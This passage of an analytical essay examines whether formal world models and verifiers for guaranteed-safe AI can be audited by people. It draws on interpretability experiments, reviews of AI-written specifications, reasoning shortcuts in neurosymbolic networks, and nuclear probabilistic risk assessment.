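In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. The 55 participants had to either approve or reject sets of rules, so guessing would give 50%. Some had to draw three winning plans before approving a set of rules, or one losing plan before rejecting it. They scored 66%, or 67% when software checked that their plans obeyed the rules. A control group that drew nothing scored 62%. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent,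 but the differences in score were not statistically significant.

When the rules allowed a loss, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that obeyed the rules. This makes sense because three winning plans may be easy to find even when a losing one exists. One participant took a more promising approach and imagined a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught.

We can't infer much from either experiment about expert auditors with good software. Most participants were new to the subject, and they had one session to learn a notation and use it. Verification software could also have answered the experimenters' question by searching the permitted plans for one that loses. But the experimenters used winning a game as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for cyclists". Software can make up for people's difficulty in predicting what rules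 imply, but it can't check the rules against an intention that nobody has written down.

These results still mean that anyone who calls a formal model readable should have to provide evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed their formal specifications were interpretable to people. None had tested this on anyone but the authors.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

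Seeing inside a model can even make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw only the formula's predictions, while others could also see the formula itself. Its shorter version used only the number of bathrooms ($350,000 each) and the floor area ($1,000 per square foot).

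People who could see the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But the formula badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer significantly reduced their corrections.

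The participants were members of the public who used the model one case at a time rather than auditing it. The researchers came closer to an audit. They picked the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. So a readable model helped people who were looking for its weak points, at least when it was this small.

### An expert review of 300 specifications

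The most relevant recent evidence comes from *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). AI systems wrote formal specifications for 300 programming problems, and all the specifications passed a set of tests and a review by AI judges. The researchers then compared each specification with the original problem and found errors in 21. They found one more when they later tried to prove that programs met the specifications.

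This is good evidence that skilled readers can find errors that automatic checks miss. It doesn't show that they found nearly all of them, since a proof can succeed even if the specification describes the wrong problem. The conditions were also favourable, because each problem was small and came with a written description to compare the specification against. A model of a hospital would be harder to audit, because nobody has a complete description of a hospital to compare it with.

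More proofs would still have missed nine of the errors. The AI had written each specification in two forms, one that states what a correct answer is and one that a computer can run on test cases. A proof showed that the two forms agreed, but in these nine cases both contained the same misunderstanding. For the basement, both forms might define a flood as 30 centimetres of water when the owner meant any water on the floor.

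Other studies have collected opinions about AI-written specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students with relevant training rated such specifications about as highly as the reference versions. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that a language model had written from food-safety regulations, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible problems. Neither result measures what share of the real errors the reviewers caught.

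### Clear rules, unclear model

An auditor can understand every rule in a model and still badly misjudge what the model implies. This is especially likely with Markov logic, because the effect of each rule's weight depends on the other weights.

An engineer who worries that one lightning strike could disable both pumps might add a rule to the Markov logic version of the basement, "either both pumps fail or neither does", with a weight of 3. This rule lowers the calculated flood risk, even though it sounds cautious. It multiplies the weight of every world in which both pumps work or both fail by about 20, and nearly all of that weight belongs to worlds in which both work. The probability that a given pump fails drops from 1% to 0.06%, while the probability that both fail stays at about 0.01%. With pump A out for a service, the calculated flood risk falls from 0.011 to 0.0016, which is below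 the limit of 0.002, so the verifier now approves the job that it used to reject.

Refitting all the weights to failure records would correct this, but the auditor would then have a new set of weights, none of which is a failure rate. In ProbLog, the engineer would add lightning as a separate fact with its own probability. The pumps' own failure rates would stay at 0.01 and the flood risk would rise, as she intended. This is a strong reason for an auditor to prefer ProbLog.

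A large model is hard to audit whatever language it is written in. A model with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules that might interact, and 166 million groups of three. At a minute per pair, checking the pairs alone would take one person about four years of full-time work. Most rules are unrelated to each other, and software can rule out many combinations, but nobody could check them all by reading. If 7% of the rules were wrong, as with the specifications that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the model would contain about 70 errors, and a review that caught 95% of them would miss three or four.

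### Reasoning shortcuts

The words in a rule can also mislead an auditor. A network that reports a "pedestrian" could be detecting something else, just as a network trained only on flood labels could swap pump A and pump B. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct answers that obey all its rules but the network has attached the wrong meanings to the words.

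In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the network learns only whether the car should have stopped in each image. A network that swaps the two concepts gets every answer right:

| In the road | Network reports | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop |
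| Both | Both | Stop |

The network can go wrong in many other ways. When there is no pedestrian and no red light, it has to report neither. In each of the other three situations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, since all three lead to "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 consistent ways to fit the training data, and only one of them is correct. More data of the same kind can't help, because the table already covers every situation.

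The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. Suppose engineers install it in an ambulance and add a rule that lets the ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance keeps going. An auditor who read both rules would find nothing wrong with them. A verifier might prove that the original car always stops for pedestrians, but the proof would apply only to what the network labels a pedestrian.

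*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) discusses a separate failure, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network trained only on the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" can satisfy it by never reporting a pedestrian.

Marconato and colleagues say that it is hard to know how common shortcuts are in real applications, but researchers have found them in many benchmarks. The most direct remedy is to train the network on some images that people have labelled with the correct concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that a method using just one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept recognition score from 4% to 96% on one artificial task and from 25% to 94% on another. A score of 100% means that the network recognises every concept perfectly.

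Shortcuts are harder to prevent with real images. According to Marconato and colleagues, none of the remedies that researchers have tried on a driving benchmark, including labelled concepts, prevented every shortcut. Ruling them all out can require labels for every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations. Extra rules sometimes help. If the model also includes a rule that red and green lights are never on together, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will violate it whenever a pedestrian appears near a green light.

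Another option is to train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ for "pedestrian" but match for "green light", an auditor knows to distrust the word "pedestrian". Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

Software can also look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates how many there are by approximate model counting. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any method is fast for every large model.

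This problem mostly affects networks that learn concepts indirectly. A developer can avoid most of it by training a pedestrian detector on labelled pedestrians and testing it separately. Reading the rules can't replace such tests, so an auditor of a model with neural parts should ask for test results for each concept.

### The tools that ARIA wants

Advocates of explicit models expect people to need tools to audit them, as well as reading them. In her 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann argues that as AI takes over finding proofs and small trusted programs check them, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people examine these by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The software would store versions of each model, record where each choice came from, and, when two people's changes conflict,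 identify the constraint they violate.

Tools like these could help an auditor decide which numbers to check first. In the basement with both pumps available, the flood risk would stay under the limit if the pumps' failure rate tripled to 3%, but would exceed it if the rate of power failures doubled to 0.2%. A program could run this comparison for every number in the model and direct the auditor to the power company's records first.

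Version control should show how an edit changes the model's answers, as well as which lines it changes. A reviewer who saw only the engineer's new lightning rule would probably accept it. If the software also showed that the service on pump A had gone from "rejected" to "approved", the reviewer would have a good reason to check the rule again.

The plan states aims, and there is still little evidence that such tools work. The best evidence comes from the apartment experiment, where a warning about an unusual case removed the harm caused by showing the formula. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, and a tool would have to find them itself. Hurley and colleagues recommend showing people edge cases automatically but didn't test this. Proof tools do find some mistakes that tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that attempting proofs exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 specifications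 that had passed every earlier check.

Hidden assumptions are the hardest to find, because a program can't vary the failure rate of a water main that the world model doesn't mention. A language model could suggest missing hazards, but this check is less reassuring if the same language model also wrote the world model.

Having to trust only the specifications and assumptions also helps less in a hospital than in software. A program's assumptions are mostly about how the computer and the programming language work, and many projects can share them. The assumptions for a hospital include every rule about its pumps, patients and staff, so people could skip checking the proofs but would still have to audit the whole world model.

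### An audit with planted errors

Researchers could test auditability on a 1,000-rule model of a simulated hospital. They would plant 40 errors in it, including wrong failure rates, rules that interact badly, missing hazards and a camera network that confuses two concepts. Professional safety-case reviewers would then have a week to find the errors, with a payment for each real error and a penalty for each false alarm. Some would get only the written rules, and others would also get the best available tools. A comparison group could ask the model any question but would not see its rules. Repeating the test with 100 rules would show how quickly the reviewers' performance falls as models grow.

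If the engineers who couldn't see the rules found as many errors as those who could, readability would not be much of an advantage, and a learned predictor that answers questions might be just as easy to audit. If engineers with tools found nearly all the errors, including the missing hazards, the advocates' claim would be well supported for models of that size. If they found most of the wrong numbers and bad interactions but few of the missing hazards, audits would be useful for correcting what a model contains, but a clean audit would be weak evidence that the model was complete.

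## How far a guarantee about the model holds in the world

Even if an audit finds no mistakes in the basement program, the verifier's result, a flood risk of 0.0011, is a fact about nine lines of code. Whether it is true of the basement depends on how well the code matches the pumps, and no proof can establish that.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this gap with a guarantee of (1 − ε)^n over n steps, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at each step. Over 10,000 steps, a little more than a year of hourly decisions, the guarantee is 0.99 if ε is one in a million, but only 0.37 if ε is one in ten thousand.

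The formula is cautious because it counts every error in the model as a disaster, when many would do no harm. But it also requires the chance of an error at each step to stay below ε, whatever happened in the earlier steps. Suppose a contractor is going to cut a cable during one of the next 10,000 hours, each equally likely. The chance of a cut in any given hour is one in 10,000, yet the model is certain to fail at some point. In cases like this the guarantee can fall to 1 − nε. With n = 10,000, that is 0 if ε is one in 10,000 and 0.99 if ε is one in a million.

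Estimating ε is the harder problem. Three million steps without an error would give 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, but at one step an hour that would take 342 years. A thousand similar buildings could supply the data in about four months, but data from four dry months would not show how well the model works in a wet winter. Errors in a probabilistic model are also hard to identify. If the model gives a pump a 1% chance of failing and the pump fails, that failure alone does not show that the model is wrong. An over-approximation is easier to check, because it is clearly wrong if an event it rules out happens.

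Even a good estimate of ε may become inaccurate once a capable planner uses the model. The estimate is based on situations that people or earlier controllers got into, and the planner may seek out situations where the model is missing a rule, as in the board game example with the missing tiebreak.

The error rate also counts against the safety limit. The basement's limit is 0.002 a week, and the calculated risk uses up 0.0011 of it. That leaves 0.0009, or about one week in 1,100, for everything the model gets wrong. Most of the uncertainty about a real basement is probably in the error rate, which the verifier doesn't calculate.

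### When both pumps fail together

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the pumps fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a lightning strike or a bad batch of bearings, disables several components. A model that puts no limit on such failures has to use the earlier worst case of 0.011 instead of 0.0011.

Some assumptions between these extremes are useful. If a share s of each pump's failures also stops the other pump, and the rest are independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.01s + (0.01(1 − s))².

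| Share of failures that hit both pumps | Highest flood risk | Within the limit of 0.002? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 | Yes |
| At most 5% | 0.0016 | Yes |
| At most 10% | 0.0021 | No |
| Any share | 0.0110 | No |

Each row assumes less than the one above it, so its assumptions are more likely to hold for the real pumps, but the verifier is less likely to approve anything. Here, the verifier stops approving once the assumed fraction of pump failures that are shared reaches about 9%. Engineers could check failure records to see whether the real fraction is lower. About 32 failures in a row, none of them shared, would give 95% confidence that it is below 9%. Thirty similar buildings would have that many failures in about a year.

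Adding pumps of the same kind helps much less when some failures stop all of them at once. If failures are independent, a third pump cuts the chance that all of them fail from 0.0001 to 0.000001. If 5% of failures stop every pump, that chance never drops below 0.0005, however many pumps are added.

### What a monitor and a backup add

A monitor watches the real system for signs that the model no longer fits. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model covers certain roads and weather. The monitor checks that the car is still within those conditions and, ideally, predicts when it is about to leave them. A backup then takes over, with its own weaker specification and a separate world model that rests on weaker assumptions.

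If a monitor and backup handle 99% of the model's errors before they cause harm, the effective ε falls from one in ten thousand to one in a million. Over 10,000 steps, this raises the guarantee from 0.37 to 0.99. But someone has to justify the 99%, and a monitor can be too slow to detect a change. For example, if the pumps wear out and their failure rate triples, a single building goes from one failure a year to three, which could look like bad luck for a long time.

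Monitoring the outcome catches some failures whose causes the model omits. A sensor that detects rising water will respond to a burst water main, though the program doesn't include one. But a float switch that turns on the same two pumps won't help in a power cut, so the backup must not depend on the parts that have failed.

Suppose instead that the sensor starts a petrol pump, which fails to start one time in 20. Even if the electric pumps always fail together, the flood risk is at most 0.011 × 0.05 = 0.00055. The verifier could approve both the basement and the service on pump A without assuming anything about how the electric pumps' failures are related to each other. The basement would still pass if the petrol pump failed 18% of the time. The argument still assumes that the petrol pump fails independently of the electric pumps, but this is easier to believe because they are quite different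 machines.

This seems the best practical answer to doubts about a model of a physical system, at least where harm develops slowly enough for something else to intervene.

### Software, where the model can be almost exact

Programs are the easiest things to model because they are already lists of exact instructions. Once someone has defined what each instruction does, software can translate a whole program into mathematics.

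The obstacle was how much work it took to prove things about the result. The proof for the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years by one count and 27 by ARIA's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

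The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned what each test checks into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small checker at the core of the proof assistant Rocq confirmed them. Testing could never cover every possible input, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. No one has to trust Claude, because the checker will reject any invalid proof a language model writes, as Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*.

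These results are much narrower than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. A library that decoded every photograph as a black square would pass Anthropic's check as long as it never crashed. The proofs cover 239 entry points, and they model each program as running in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude also had to patch some of the libraries first, so the proofs for those libraries don't apply to the unpatched copies people already use.

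Most laptops and servers have x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof to cover the entire behaviour of a Linux process running a statically linked 64-bit x86 program. A statically linked program's file includes the standard library code (glibc) it needs. Like Anthropic's proof, Leip's is about the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate it. Even for seL4, extending the proofs to a new type of processor takes time. In August, Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that the ARM version stops applications from learning information without authorisation, more than two years after proving that version's code correct.

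Bugs remain possible in any part of the computer that the model leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the code that Lean programs rely on when they run. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

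Even in software, a gap remains between the model and the world, but it is small and many programs share it. A flaw in the model of a processor affects every proof that uses that model, and fixing the flaw once benefits them all. A mistake about one hospital's wiring, by contrast, has to be found at that hospital.

### Fifty years of nuclear risk models

Nuclear power is the best test of explicit probabilistic models of physical equipment. A plant's risk study starts with events such as a burst pipe or a fire. For each event, an event tree branches according to whether each safety system works, and a fault tree traces how each system could fail. These studies contain large numbers of such trees (Lochbaum, 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*).

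The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Nathan Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes how use of the method grew. (This is not the Siu who tested people on capture the flag.) In 1985 the Commission drew on such assessments when it let the Indian Point plants keep operating. Many countries now require them.

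The main output is the core damage frequency, the average number of times a year that a reactor's fuel would be seriously damaged. In the US studies that Siu and colleagues cite, it ranges from 4 to 80 per million reactor-years for boiling-water reactors. Estimates based on actual accidents worldwide are higher, at 100 to 2,000 per million. In one count, the physicist Thomas Cochran found six damaged reactors in 15,400 reactor-years: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If every reactor had matched the highest US figure, the expected number would be about 1.2, and the chance of six or more would be about one in 600.

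That calculation treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent, the same mistake as with the pumps, although one earthquake and tsunami damaged all three. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is four, and the chance of at least four is about 4%.

The Commission undertook its project in response to critics who made this comparison after Fukushima. Siu and colleagues object that the comparison treats all reactors as alike, although estimates differ by more than a factor of ten within the United States alone, and that it ignores decades of safety improvements. The objection is reasonable, since Fermi 1 was an experimental sodium-cooled design and Chernobyl was a Soviet type unlike any American power plant. Without them, two accidents remain, which would be unsurprising if the highest American estimate were typical of the world's reactors but very surprising if the lowest were.

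Critics also complained that the studies had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues reply that risk studies "do not make predictions". A model of two fair dice gives 7 as the most likely total without predicting that the next roll will be 7. This defends the studies against a single surprising accident, but not against a long record of surprises, just as a dozen double sixes in a row would give reason to doubt that the dice are fair.

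Fukushima also shows how much one missing dependence can matter. In a hypothetical plant, grid power fails once in 20 years and each of two diesel generators has a 1% chance of not starting. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 200,000 years. But if a once-in-1,000-years flood would cut off the grid and disable both generators, the plant loses all power about 200 times as often, even though the original figures for the grid and the generators were correct.

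The real record fits this pattern. Estimated failure rates for individual components have generally agreed with operating experience, as have estimates for four of the five types of safety system that analysts compared; the fifth had too little data. The estimate of overall risk is much harder to confirm. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, find the method defective "notably when quantifying risk at an absolute overall level" and recommend using accident statistics alongside it. Confirming the lowest American estimate of core damage frequency with 95% confidence would take 750,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 1,700 years of operation by today's reactors worldwide.

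Analysts do add missing causes, sometimes only after an accident. The 1975 study included only a cursory analysis of that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and detailed fire models followed. But a French study in 1990 found by analysis alone that a shut-down reactor can be about as risky as one at full power. So one advantage of explicit models is that they can reveal dangers nobody has experienced.

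A nuclear risk study is still not the kind of verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues want. The Commission asks analysts for realistic estimates and leaves it to decision-makers to add caution, whereas a sound over-approximation has the caution built in. The Commission also compares average values with its guidelines. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the core damage frequency is probably between 1 and 100 per million reactor-years, with an average of 27. If the limit were 50, that plant would pass on its average even though the upper end of the range is twice the limit. After fifty years, nuclear regulators still treat the result as only one input to the decision.

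### People

Models of society have no comparable record. Bank regulation may come closest, because banks have used statistical models since the 1990s to estimate how much they could lose. Many of those estimates proved far too low in 2008, when losses that had looked unrelated occurred together. The models mostly extrapolated from past prices and contained few rules about causes, so they aren't a direct test of probabilistic logic. But a written causal model would have had to include the hidden connections between those losses to avoid the same error.

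Some of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest need much more complex world models than others. For translating code from one language to another, the model needs only conditions on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For medical diagnosis, it must cover the human body and the environmental causes of disease. For an AI that stabilises the climate, it must cover the climate's response to every intervention. The paper describes each model in a sentence or so, but a team today could expect to write down and check only the first.

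Modeling a hospital would require all these kinds of model at once. Its software could be covered by proofs and its generators by fault trees, while its staff would be represented by a list of things they might do. If harm can arise from any of these parts, the overall guarantee can't be stronger than the weakest guarantee for a single part.

### Where cheap proof leaves the work

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes getting the model and the specification right. They work for a company that sells help with both, but their evidence is good. One research team asked Claude to model etcd, a widely used database, and Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that etcd uses. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to the real code. In the team's benchmark, models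 written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

Specifications can go wrong more subtly. In another of their examples, an AI had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement never applies and is trivially provable. A specification for the basement that limited floods only "when both pumps are running and both have failed" would be just as easy to satisfy.

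Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports the same kind of gap in a blockchain's code, where a proof about the design can miss a bug if the implementation departs from the design. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone has verified it.

In software, the problem has two good workarounds. One is to take specifications from existing tests, as Anthropic's researchers did, or to use a property that almost every program should have, such as never crashing. The other, which Tolmach and Klaus recommend, is to derive the model from the code mechanically, or at least to run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Neither transfers well to a hospital, because it has no source code to translate and nobody can run it a million times to see where the model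 differs.

After Fukushima, critics of nuclear risk analysis disputed which events the fault trees included and whether the totals were believable, not whether analysts had added them up correctly. Easier proofs would not have settled either dispute, so for physical systems, getting the model right was probably the bottleneck long before AI could write proofs.

### Counting surprises

The main question is whether anyone can estimate ε for a physical system and have the estimate hold. Major accidents are too rare to test this, but hospitals have many smaller failures, such as a ward losing power for a minute or a drop in oxygen pressure. Engineers at several hundred hospitals could write models that give an upper limit on how often each kind of failure will happen and list the combinations of failures that should never happen. An independent body would hold the models and count the combinations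 that occur despite being ruled out and the failures that happen more often than their limits.

After three years, engineers would estimate ε from the surprises, then test the estimate over the next three. If it held, and the limits were tight enough to allow normal maintenance, guarantees about this kind of equipment would deserve some trust. The causes of the surprises would matter as much as their number. Engineers would need more data if the modeled failure rates were wrong, and backups of a different type if failures shared a cause. If most surprises came from causes that no model included, engineers would have little basis for deciding how much margin to add.

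Then half the hospitals would let an AI plan their maintenance. A verifier would check each job against the model, and engineers could veto it. If surprises became more common at those hospitals, the AI would be finding the places where the models are wrong, and an ε measured under human planners could not support a guarantee about an AI.
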